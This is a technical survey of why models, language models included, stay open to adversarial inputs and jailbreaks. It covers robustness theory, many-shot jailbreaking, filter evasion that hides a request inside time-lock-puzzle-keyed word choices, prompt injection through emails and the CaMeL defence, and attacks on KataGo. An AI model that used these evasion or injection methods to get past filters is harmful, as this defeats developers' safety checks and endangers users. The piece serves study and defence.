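Real models are much less robust than the theorems allow, which suggests that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a region that contained 1% of a set of handwritten digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so the geometry of the data would allow errors to be about five times as far away.

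Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) turned this into a general method in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. A program looks for a region that contains a given share of the images but has as few other images as possible close to it. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) improved the search in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. For small colour photos and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, they found that concentration would still allow a model to be robust on more than 93% of photos, up from a previous estimate of about 82%. By comparison, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) tested 18 networks in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, and one of the most robust was robust on 71%.

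The 93% figure describes a hypothetical set of errors, and no one has built a classifier that makes exactly those errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also objects that these estimates ignore the labels. A real classifier's errors won't necessarily fall where they do the least damage, so the true limit may be lower. Even so, the gap is good evidence that something other than concentration makes today's image classifiers fragile.

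The sphere theorem does not constrain a model with no errors, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one. They used a network whose mathematical form suited the two spheres, and with fresh data at every step it learned a perfect boundary with no adversarial examples. When they limited the training data to a million points, the same kind of network still made no errors on random tests, but 325 of its 500 learned coefficients were outside the range that a perfect boundary needs. They also started a network at a perfect solution and continued with ordinary training. The average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps a search could find errors. So zero error was possible on this task, but training for good average performance could lead away from it.

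People are the best evidence that robust vision is possible on real images. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the changes that fool networks don't fool people. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) count this as evidence that a robust classifier exists, though they add that people's error rate is low but not zero, citing examples from Elsayed and colleagues. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images. For most of the images, their accuracy was well above chance. This suggests that people can notice some of what the network responds to, but it doesn't show that they would mislabel the images themselves. However, people have faced much weaker attacks than networks have, because nobody can calculate which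 change to each pixel would most confuse a human brain.

### A robust model may exist but be too hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues list four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Finding one takes too much training data.
3. There is enough data, but finding one takes too much computation.
4. Nobody has found the right algorithm yet.

They argue against the second reason by proving that, for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists then a fairly small number of examples is enough to identify it. But the algorithm in the proof may have to compare an exponential number of candidates, so the third reason remains open.

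They constructed a task with two classes of points to show that the third reason is possible. An algorithm can quickly learn a simple linear rule that separates the classes, but small changes to the inputs make that rule fail. Another rule separates the classes even under large changes. It depends on a few directions hidden in a high-dimensional space, where each class looks almost exactly like random noise to anyone measuring averages. The proof covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, which include the usual ways of training neural networks. Any such algorithm needs a number of measurements that grows exponentially with the dimension to learn a rule that resists even small changes.

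In *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018) then constructed a task that is hard for every efficient algorithm if a standard cryptographic assumption is true. The robust classifier for this task tolerates changes about as large as the inputs themselves.

A developer can't use a robust model that would take longer than the age of the universe to find. But both tasks were designed to be hard, and nobody has shown that recognising cats, or refusing to help with weapons, is hard in the same way. People's vision is robust, which suggests that finding a robust model isn't impossible, at least for images.

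*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) proves that a common kind of image network has adversarial examples even when its parameters are random, as they are before training. To produce a robust model, training therefore has to remove a weakness that is already there.

### Smooth models need many parameters

A model's size may also limit how robust it can be. Bubeck and Sellke's *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021) measures robustness by a model's Lipschitz constant L, the most its output can change per unit of change in the input. If L is 2 and the output must change by 1 to flip a decision, the input must change by at least 0.5.

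The law assumes n training examples with d dimensions each, drawn from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of several. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit them more closely than it could by learning only the true pattern. If the model has p parameters of reasonable size, then L is at least of order

√(nd/p).

A model can fit n examples with about n parameters, but L is then at least about √d. To keep L near 1, it needs about nd parameters, or d times as many.

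The proof starts with a single smooth function and random labels of +1 or −1. On concentrated data, a smooth function has almost the same value nearly everywhere, so it is very unlikely to match a random mix of labels. The chance that it fits all n examples is at most about e^(−nd/L²). Trying many functions raises the chance that one fits, but a model with p parameters can represent only about e^p noticeably different functions. For one of them to be likely to fit, p must be at least nd/L², which can be rearranged to give the law.

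Bubeck and Sellke compared their law with real networks, in a calculation they call highly speculative. For 60,000 handwritten digits, they put the effective number of dimensions between 15 and 150, so a robust model should need between 1 million and 10 million parameters. The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained became robust at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photos, the law suggests 10 to 100 billion parameters, but the networks trained for robustness at the time had at most about a billion. Perhaps those networks lacked robustness only because they were too small.

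*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) relaxes the assumption of concentrated data, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and data in which each example depends on the one before. These results make the law more general, but it remains a minimum requirement, so a model with enough parameters may still be fragile. The law also does not apply to a model whose training stops before it starts to fit the noise.

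### Useful features that are easy to flip

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explain adversarial examples differently, as a result of the model learning something true about the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is robustly useful if this average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each picture. Some features are useful but not robust. A faint texture might predict "cat" reliably even though nobody can see it and a tiny change can reverse it. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not people would use it.

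In their main experiment, they took a photo of, say, a dog and changed it very slightly so that a network classified it as a cat. They then labelled it "cat". They altered and relabelled every photo in the training set this way, choosing a new class for each. To a person, the labels looked wrong, but a new network trained only on these photos did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. The tiny changes must therefore have contained real information that networks can use to recognise cats.

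Another experiment used a training set that kept only the features a robust network used. Ordinary training on this set produced a fairly robust network, so the weakness came partly from the data and not only from the training method. The same procedure with an ordinary network's features produced a network that was accurate but had almost no robustness.

This account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed some that don't use such features. According to *On the Computational Entanglement of Distant Features in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2023), later work found that the fragile features are much less useful when a network learns without labels or transfers what it has learned to a new task. But the account does explain how a network can meet its training objective and still not do what people wanted. It also implies that developers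 can remove much of the weakness by giving up some useful information.

A newer explanation is that adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. The overlap does little harm when only a few features are active at once, but an attacker can raise many features slightly at the same time. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising each by 0.1 raises the target by 0.5.

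Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether adversarial examples arise from superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. In toy networks that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions, more overlap generally made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. On a real image network, they could test only whether adversarial training reduced overlap, and only with an indirect measure. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) similarly concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary. If superposition is a major cause, a network made robust by reducing overlap can store fewer features than a less robust network of the same size. This agrees with the law of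 robustness, which also requires a larger model for robustness.

Salvatore and colleagues studied the set of pictures that a network confidently puts in one class. They started from random noise, adjusted it until the network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence, and measured how many dimensions the resulting pictures varied in. For an ordinary network, they varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real photos of one class vary in only about 10 to 20. The network therefore classifies as cats a vast number of pictures that look like noise to a person, and any given picture is close to some of them. The number of dimensions was lower for more robust networks, but it was still about 250 for the best. The samples started to look like the right animal only for a few classes with the lowest numbers.

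These measurements don't prove that the extra dimensions cause the weakness. Random noise varies in every dimension, so if a network needs only a tiny change to classify it as a cat, the changed samples will still vary in nearly all of them. A high dimension count may therefore partly reflect how close errors are.

### What carries over to language models

A language model accepts inputs up to some maximum length, so the number of possible inputs is finite. If every input has at least one acceptable reply, a huge table that lists one for each input would never violate the policy. If refusing is always acceptable, neither would a program that refuses everything. So no theorem about the geometry of inputs can show that every possible model must violate its policy. If some violations must remain, the reason has to be limits on what developers can train or the need to keep the model useful.

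We can apply the concentration theorems to a language model by counting an input as an error if its chance of a violation, v(x), is above the tolerance ε. The theorem for lists of independent symbols looks like the best fit. If each input has 10,000 symbols and 1% of inputs are errors, a standard bound shows that changing 230 symbols is enough to reach an error from at least half of all inputs. But the words in a real prompt depend heavily on each other, and it isn't clear that real prompts are concentrated in the required sense.

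The number of changed tokens is also a poor measure of distance. Deleting the word "not" can reverse which replies are acceptable, while translating a request into French changes nearly every token but not which replies are acceptable. And a jailbreak doesn't have to be close to any particular input, so a theorem that every input has errors nearby matters much less for a chatbot than for a self-driving car's camera.

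The relation between random noise and the nearest error applies to language models more as a general lesson than as a formula. Language models turn each token into a list of numbers, and the distances in Ford's formula make sense for those numbers. But an outsider can only send tokens, and the nearest error may not correspond to any actual text. Still, language models show a similar gap between random and directed search. In FAR.AI's test of Grok 4.5, for example, attacks guided by an expert succeeded far more often than random ones.

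The law of robustness probably matters less because it applies only to models that fit the noise in their training data, and a language model that sees most of its training text once may never do so. The hardness results concern learning in general, so they could matter more. But they define robustness by a distance between inputs, and nobody knows whether following a policy is a hard task in their sense.

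Fragile features seem the most relevant to jailbreaks. During refusal training, the wording, language or format of harmful requests may predict the right response almost as well as the harm itself. A model that relies on such cues would do well on similar requests, but an attacker could change the cues and keep the harm. Salvatore and colleagues suggest a related problem, which they haven't tested. For any next token, exponentially many meaningless sequences probably make a model likely to produce it. That might explain gibberish attacks, but it wouldn't explain the many jailbreaks that are readable stories or false claims of authority.

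A version of the relabelling experiment could test how much refusals depend on fragile cues. Researchers would make small edits to harmless requests until a model refused them, then train a new model to refuse only these edited requests. If the new model also refused harmful requests, the edits must have contained cues that predict harm without being harmful themselves.

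## Does a system that takes almost any instruction have to be open to bad ones?

A general-purpose chatbot is useful because people can ask it for things its developer never thought of. Several researchers argue that this flexibility guarantees some inputs will break its policy. No theorem so far shows that every general-purpose model must have jailbreaks, and it is logically possible for a system to follow good instructions and refuse bad ones. But some of the arguments identify conditions under which a model will have jailbreaks, and real models have come close to meeting those conditions. The systems with the firmest guarantees take fewer kinds of instruction, or take instructions from fewer people.

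### How a prompt brings out a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model that has not yet received a prompt as a probability distribution P over texts. They split it into a badly behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

The bad component, P₋, might be what the model learned from abusive web forums, for example, and P₊ what it learned from everything else. Safety training makes α, the weight on P₋, very small.

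A prompt changes the weights. If a text s is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, reading s makes it more likely that the rest of the text will come from P₋ too. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

odds of P₋ after s = [α/(1 − α)] × [P₋(s)/P₊(s)].

Suppose α is one in a million and each sentence of the prompt is 7.4 times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so each sentence provides about 2 nats of evidence, where nats are units of evidence measured in natural logarithms. Odds of one in a million correspond to −13.8 nats, so the two components become equally probable after about seven sentences.

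| Sentences in the prompt | Weight on the bad component |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 2% |
| 7 | 55% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

Making the bad component rarer helps only a little. If α falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, the attacker needs 14 sentences instead of 7.

The theorem itself uses a score for each sentence, from −1 for very bad behaviour to +1 for very good. It assumes that P₋ has an average score of at most some negative number γ after every possible prompt, and that each further sentence written by P₋ provides more than β nats of evidence on average. Then, for any small ε, there is a prompt of about

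(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With the numbers above and ε = 0.01, that is ten sentences.

Wolf and colleagues also worked out how much some common defences help. If the developer starts every prompt with text that encourages good behaviour, the attacker needs extra sentences in proportion to the length of that text. In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for P₊, so the attacker also has to outweigh those. A developer can also generate n replies and show only the best one. This adds log n to the sum in brackets, so if the developer chooses from 1,000 replies, the attacker needs only three or four more sentences at 2 nats each.

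To test the theory, Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for P₋. The ordinary chat model began to behave badly after being given about three sentences from this copy. They estimated β at around 20 nats for the chat model, far more than in the example above, and at about a fifth of that for the version without safety training. They conjecture that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinctive, so that each bad sentence in a prompt has more effect.

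### What the mixture theorem takes for granted

The argument depends on the assumption that the bad component stays bad whatever the prompt, and that every further sentence adds evidence for it. The formula for P adds no assumption, because any distribution can be split into two parts.

A small chance of a violation doesn't imply that some prompt will make it large, because a model can violate its policy occasionally without having such a component. For example, if a model produces a bad sentence one time in a million regardless of what came before, no prompt makes a violation more likely. A run of n bad sentences has a probability of 10^(−6n), so a component that misbehaves for n sentences in a row can have a weight of at most about 10^(−6n). A longer prompt favors the bad component more, but its weight, the α in the theorem, shrinks just as fast, so the component never takes over.

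Real language models aren't like this, because they learn to continue a text in the style it began in. But a chat model also learns that different parts of a text have different writers. Markers in its input separate the user's messages from the assistant's, and during training it sees polite replies to users' rude or harmful messages. It could learn to treat a user's bad sentences as evidence about the user, not about how the assistant will reply.

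The theorem also applies only if α is above zero. Language models normally give every text some probability, so α is rarely exactly zero, but it can be so small that the attack would need a prompt too long to use. If log 1/α were 20,000 nats and each sentence gave the attacker 2 nats, the prompt would need 10,000 sentences, which might be more than the model accepts. Wolf and colleagues agree that a limit on prompt length could in theory protect a model.

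Finally, the theorem covers only the score of the model's next sentence. An attacker who wants a long, technically correct plan also needs the bad component to be competent.

### Learning from examples in the prompt

Millière reaches a similar conclusion without using a mixture. His argument starts from in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a task from the prompt without any change to its parameters. For example, if a prompt contains a few English sentences with French translations, the model will translate the next English sentence. Developers rely on this ability too. After Microsoft's Bing Chat produced declarations of love for a journalist in 2023, Microsoft improved its behaviour by adding instructions to the hidden text in front of each conversation. An attacker's instructions exploit the same ability, so Millière concludes that developers can't fix the weakness without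 making models much less capable.

The best evidence for this view came from many-shot prompting. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, put invented conversations in front of a forbidden request, in each of which an assistant had complied with a similar request. On Claude 2.0, five examples had no effect, but 256 worked consistently. If P is the model's probability of giving a particular harmful reply, the average of −log P after n examples followed the curve

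C n^(−s) + K.

This is a power law in the number of examples in a single prompt, whereas the one for Best-of-N sampling was in the number of separate tries. On a graph with logarithmic scales, C is the curve's intercept, which sets its height, and s is its slope. K is the level the curve eventually approaches. Harmless tasks, such as answering quiz questions, followed the same kind of curve. Larger models tended to need fewer examples.

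Ordinary safety training raised the intercept but didn't reduce the slope. Anil and colleagues then trained models to give good replies to many-shot attacks of up to ten examples, and the slope still hardly changed. Raising the intercept only increases the number of examples an attacker needs. If s is 0.5 and K is zero, doubling C quadruples that number. In terms of the mixture theorem, training had reduced α without reducing the evidence each example provides.

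The curve doesn't quite match that theorem. With a constant amount of evidence per example, −log P would fall in a straight line and then exponentially, much faster than a power law. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) tested a Bayesian formula and compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after its developer trained it to follow instructions. This training had lowered the starting weight on unsafe behaviour, but enough examples still brought it out, as Wolf and colleagues would predict. Power laws and other curves fitted the data from seven real models about as well as the Bayesian formula, so Arora and colleagues don't claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian.

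More recent work suggests that training can change the slope. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 training examples, a mix of normal conversations and many-shot attacks that ended with a good reply. The slope became flatter on all four test sets and disappeared or reversed on three. Attacks with the maximum number of examples had often succeeded before this training and almost never did afterward. The model also refused fewer harmless requests, and it could still learn a harmless task from examples in its prompt.

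One likely reason for the difference is that Ackerman and Panickssery trained on longer attacks, with up to 65 examples. They tested on attacks with at most 48 examples, so they didn't measure what happens beyond the lengths in the training data. They estimated that on one test set the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples, four times as many as fit in the 8,192 tokens they allowed. Some current models accept a million tokens or more, but nobody seems to have published this slope for the leading models of 2026, so it isn't known whether the 2024 result still holds for them.

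Models may not even have been learning from the bad examples. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that long prompts full of harmless or meaningless text worked about as well on Llama models as prompts full of harmful examples, and sometimes better. These prompts also began with an instruction designed to get around refusals. If length is a large part of the problem, safety training may have included too few long prompts, which developers can correct.

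Defences outside the training process also helped. In one test, Anil and colleagues put warnings before and after the prompt, and the attack's success rate fell from 61% to 2%. Anthropic's summary of this work, also called *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), says that a shorter limit on prompts would stop the attack completely, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

These results count against the strong form of Millière's argument. In the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, training made the model much less responsive to bad examples while leaving it able to learn from good ones. Training can therefore reduce one ability without removing the other, at least in a small model and for one kind of attack.

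### Hiding an instruction from a filter

The mixture theorem concerns a model on its own, but separate filters provide much of the protection around today's leading models. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) use cryptography to argue that filters have limits too.

Their main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. To make one, someone multiplies two secret prime numbers, p and q, to get n, then chooses a number r and asks for

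r^(2^t) mod n.

This is the result of squaring r, squaring the answer, and so on t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n. Anyone who knows only n has to do the squarings one after another, and using more computers doesn't help. But the person who knows p and q can shorten the calculation by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the slow method takes ten squarings. The quick method divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 60, which leaves 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16. In a real puzzle, the primes have hundreds of digits and t is enormous.

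The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker makes a puzzle, finds the answer by the quick method and uses it as the key to encrypt a forbidden request. To anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle, the puzzle and the encrypted request look like random bits.
2. The attacker takes a program that writes innocent prompts. The program makes many random choices, such as whether to write "big" or "large", and the attacker uses the bits to make these choices.
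3. The filter reads the prompt, which looks exactly like any other innocent prompt. It would have to solve the puzzle to find the request, and it doesn't have time.
4. The model recovers the bits from the choice of words, solves the puzzle by the slow method, decrypts the request and answers it.

Ball and colleagues' Theorem 1 generalizes this. For any program that writes a wide enough variety of innocent prompts, there is a model and a second program that writes adversarial prompts about as quickly as the first. These adversarial prompts can get harmful replies from the model, and no filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell them from innocent ones. The theorem assumes that the filter can't see inside the model and that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.

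This shows that some possible model defeats every fast prompt filter, but not that any existing model does. The model in the proof contains a procedure for finding hidden messages, and there is no obvious reason normal training would produce one. An attacker would have to tell an ordinary model to decode the prompt, and a filter could detect that instruction and block it. If the model answers in plain language, a second filter can check the answer.

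Theorem 4 is about output filters. For every model, there is a second model that runs about as fast, and a standard of harm by which the second model's outputs are harmful, such that no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's outputs. This holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model, again if time-lock puzzles exist. Neither the model nor the filter can consult the standard, which Ball and colleagues think of as depending on what happens in the world when somebody acts on the output.

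In the proof, whether an output is harmful depends on the solution to a puzzle that would take any efficient program far too long. That doesn't fit a weapons guide, because a capable filter should be able to read any guide that an attacker can read and follow. The theorem is more relevant to harms that appear only in an output's consequences, such as Ball and colleagues' example of a complicated business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. A human judge might not recognise that as a violation either, so better filters alone wouldn't solve the problem.

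Ball and colleagues accept that the model in Theorem 1 is contrived, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole more than $60 million from a contract on the Ethereum blockchain through a weakness that people had seen as a theoretical curiosity. That is a good reason to keep such constructions in mind, but it doesn't show how often they become real attacks. The Ethereum weakness was already in software that people were using, while the hidden decoder would first have to get into a model. Someone who tampered with training might put it there. Ball and colleagues show that if the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter far more powerful than the model can't detect the attacker's prompts.

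### Undecidability

Some people use Henry Rice's 1953 theorem to argue that nobody can ever verify an AI system. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. It shows that no single method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has the property. "Never violates the policy" is such a property.

The proof uses any program A and a chatbot that runs A whenever it receives a message, then prints something forbidden. The chatbot violates its policy if and only if A eventually stops. A method that could check every chatbot for violations could therefore determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for all programs.

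But a developer doesn't have to check every possible program, only the one it plans to release. A chatbot that always prints "no" never gives anyone a weapons guide, and Rice's theorem doesn't stop anyone from proving that. Engineers have proved much larger programs correct, including the core of an operating system, by writing them so that a proof was possible.

Rice's theorem also depends on programs that can run forever. A language model has finitely many possible inputs, so a program could in principle calculate the chance of a violation for each one. That would take far too long, but the problem is decidable. An agent that can run code and store unlimited data is closer to the programs in the theorem, but the developer can limit what the agent does to make it easier to verify.

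### Stronger filters and missing knowledge

Theorem 1 fails if the filter has as much computing time as the model. Ball and colleagues object that such a filter would itself need aligning, and that a developer who had a trustworthy one could use it in place of the model. But a filter only has to allow or block, which is easier than answering every request well. An attacker who fools the filter still has to get the model to comply, often with the same text. Models can also detect many violations that they fail to refuse, as Grok 4.5 did in FAR.AI's test.

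A developer can also monitor a model's chain of thought or internal activity, which an outside filter has no access to. This fits Ball and colleagues' conclusion that safety has to come partly from inside the model. But powerful filters are expensive to run on every message, and even a very good one may miss a harmful task that someone has split into harmless parts.

Another option is to remove the dangerous capability. If a model has never learned how to make a certain weapon, no short prompt will get instructions for it. In the mixture theorem, this means α is zero or the bad component is incompetent. The instruction training that Arora and colleagues studied had a weaker effect, making unsafe behaviour less likely at first but not preventing the model from returning to it.

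Removing knowledge from a model works best when the knowledge is rare and technical. It is much harder in cybersecurity, where attacks and ordinary programming overlap. It can't work for insults, because any model that understands English has the words to write them. A capable model might also reconstruct missing knowledge from general science or from documents the attacker supplies.

### Keeping data apart from instructions

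Many AI agents read emails and web pages written by strangers. In a prompt injection, a stranger hides an instruction in one of these texts, and the agent carries it out as if it came from the user. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that defences will remain brittle if they depend on a model detecting the injection. It proposes designs that prevent an untrusted text from triggering any harmful action after an agent has read it, but agents built this way can no longer do arbitrary tasks.

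CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is one such system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A quarantined model reads the untrusted texts but can't use tools. An interpreter runs the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks it against security rules before every action.

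Suppose a user asks the agent to send some meeting notes to the address in a colleague's latest email. The plan is to find the email, extract the address and send the notes. If the email also contains an instruction to delete every file, the agent won't delete them, because the plan has no step that deletes files and the model that reads the email can't add one. The email could still contain a false address. But the interpreter records that the address came from an email, and a rule can stop it from sending private notes to that address.

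This guarantee doesn't depend on either language model resisting the attack. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, CaMeL stopped nearly all prompt injections, and its performance on the tasks stayed comparable. But the rules and the code that enforces them still have to be correct. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that CaMeL writes its plans in a restricted form of Python, and that some of its features make it difficult to give strong guarantees about the flow of data. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL with temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, to help verify plans before they run.

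The loss in performance is much larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Such an agent normally decides what to click after seeing each screen, but CaMeL's planner isn't allowed to see any of them. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in every situation it could foresee. The average plan had about 40 branches, compared with four on AgentDojo. With leading models, the system kept at most 57% of the performance of a normal agent.

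Strangers can't add steps to these plans either, but they can influence which branch the agent takes. A web page might disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent clicks on it while following a legitimate plan. Security rules help less here than with emails, because "send this file to this address" has a clear meaning that a rule can check, while the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking a second model to check, but they could design attacks that got past each defence.

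CaMeL protects users from third parties, but it treats the user's own requests as trusted, so its planner has to recognise a user's jailbreak just as any other chatbot would. To get a comparable guarantee that users can't break its policy, a developer would have to restrict what users can ask. A bank could offer its customers twenty operations and verify each of them, but the system would no longer take almost any instruction.

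## When search finds a violation, is the fault in the model or in the policy?

A search reports a violation when its judge decides that a reply breaks the policy. Sometimes the model has plainly done what the policy forbids, as when language models got one-digit sums wrong after someone inserted misleading text. In other cases the policy contradicts itself or doesn't settle whether the reply is allowed. Researchers found five pairs of rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, that no reply can satisfy together. The judge can also misread the reply, and changing only the judge has moved one attack's reported success rate from 6% to 88%.

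### Models break clear rules too

*Frontier Language Models Are Not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (Freeman, Culp and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on one-digit additions, to avoid arguments about what counts as good behaviour. The researchers inserted misleading text before the end of each question. One language model wrote candidate texts, and the researchers kept those that made a target model give a wrong answer. This worked on every model they tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2. Getting a particular wrong answer was almost as easy as getting any wrong answer. These models are long out of date, but they could all normally do these sums, so neither an unclear rule nor a lack of ability explains the failures.

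The team then trained a smaller PaLM 2 model to resist such attacks. Before training, the model accepted a false equation almost immediately. Afterwards, it took thousands of copies of it to change the model's answer. The training also helped against most of the hand-written attacks it hadn't covered, but one kind still worked. Small changes to the end of the prompt could also undo the protection. Using 30,000 training examples instead of 500 made no appreciable difference on new attacks, and too much training made the model worse at unrelated tasks, such as copying text.

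Games also have exact rules. The program KataGo plays Go far better than any human, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents specifically to beat it. Their method could query KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. One opponent won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, by tricking it into passing too early. This ended the game while the opponent was ahead on points, because the scoring rules gave KataGo no credit for territory that still had enemy stones in it. One could blame the scoring rules, since human players would normally agree that those stones were lost, but KataGo had trained under the same rules.

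Wang and colleagues then blocked this trick and trained another opponent. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring, so its wins didn't depend on how points are counted. This opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. It otherwise played so poorly that amateurs could beat it. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs.

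*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences, and all of them failed. In the first, KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after the attacker trained further against it, the attacker won 92% of games. Tseng and colleagues then alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat every earlier attacker, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games. Changing the type of neural network didn't help. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring, and people found the new versions no harder to defend against than the old one.

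Failure is harder to define in Go than in arithmetic, because the rules settle who has won but don't label each move as acceptable or unacceptable, and nobody can compute the best move in every position. The evidence against KataGo is that it kept losing through mistakes that an amateur would avoid. Together with the arithmetic results, this shows that a perfect specification does not produce compliance. The trained systems still failed when an attacker adapted, even though researchers could generate and check as many training examples as they liked.

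Language models can also break rules that they state themselves. In *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), four models all claimed that they would refuse every request for advice on poisoning animals. Their scores for consistency with that rule ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 once the tests included rewordings and other harmful variants. The models also tended to claim that they would refuse to help with religious proselytising, but their average consistency with that rule was only 0.012. Writing about a religion is usually harmless, so the fault there was probably in the stated rule rather than the behaviour.

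### When the policy contradicts itself or leaves a case open

Let F(x) again be the set of replies the policy forbids on input x. If two rules conflict on x, F(x) contains every possible reply, so the chance of a violation, v(x), is 1 for any model. If a rule is vague, F(x) could be any of several sets, and the same reply can be a violation under one and acceptable under another.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for such cases on a large scale. They started from 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They then had language models write requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a thrilling story about teenage shoplifters with no moral lesson. Twelve models answered more than 300,000 of these requests,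 and a language model scored how strongly each answer favoured each value, from 0 to 6. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on over 70,000.

This method assumes that models trained on a clear rule should behave alike, so disagreement may point to an unclear rule. To check, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge whether five OpenAI models followed the Model Spec. By the judges' majority vote, all five models failed on 0.7% of the requests where they largely agreed and on 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. Some of these failures came from conflicting rules. For example, under the Model Spec, models should assume good intentions but also avoid helping with harm, and these rules can conflict when information is useful to both researchers and attackers. Other failures came from vague wording. The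 Model Spec requires an "objective point of view", but it isn't obvious what that would be when a user asks about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions. One model stressed fairness and another stressed market forces.

Outright contradictions still seem to be rare. Even where the models disagreed most, at least one of them gave an acceptable reply to about 90% of the requests, so the policy allowed some reply to those requests. When all five fail, they may share a fault, since they come from the same company. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, although the Model Spec tells them to present views from anywhere on the spectrum of opinion. Zhang and colleagues see a tension between rules here, but the five models could equally be breaking the same rule.

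The judges disagreed too. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% of 5,000 replies, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5%. On average, two judges gave the same verdict 72% of the time, but judges who flagged 40% of replies at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Fleiss' kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieved:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42,

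where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. When a parent asked for a science course without evolution or climate change, one judge accepted a reply that left them out because it contained nothing false. Another marked the omission itself as inaccurate. If an objection from any one judge is enough, the share of high-disagreement requests on which all five models failed rises from 9.7% to 49.4%.

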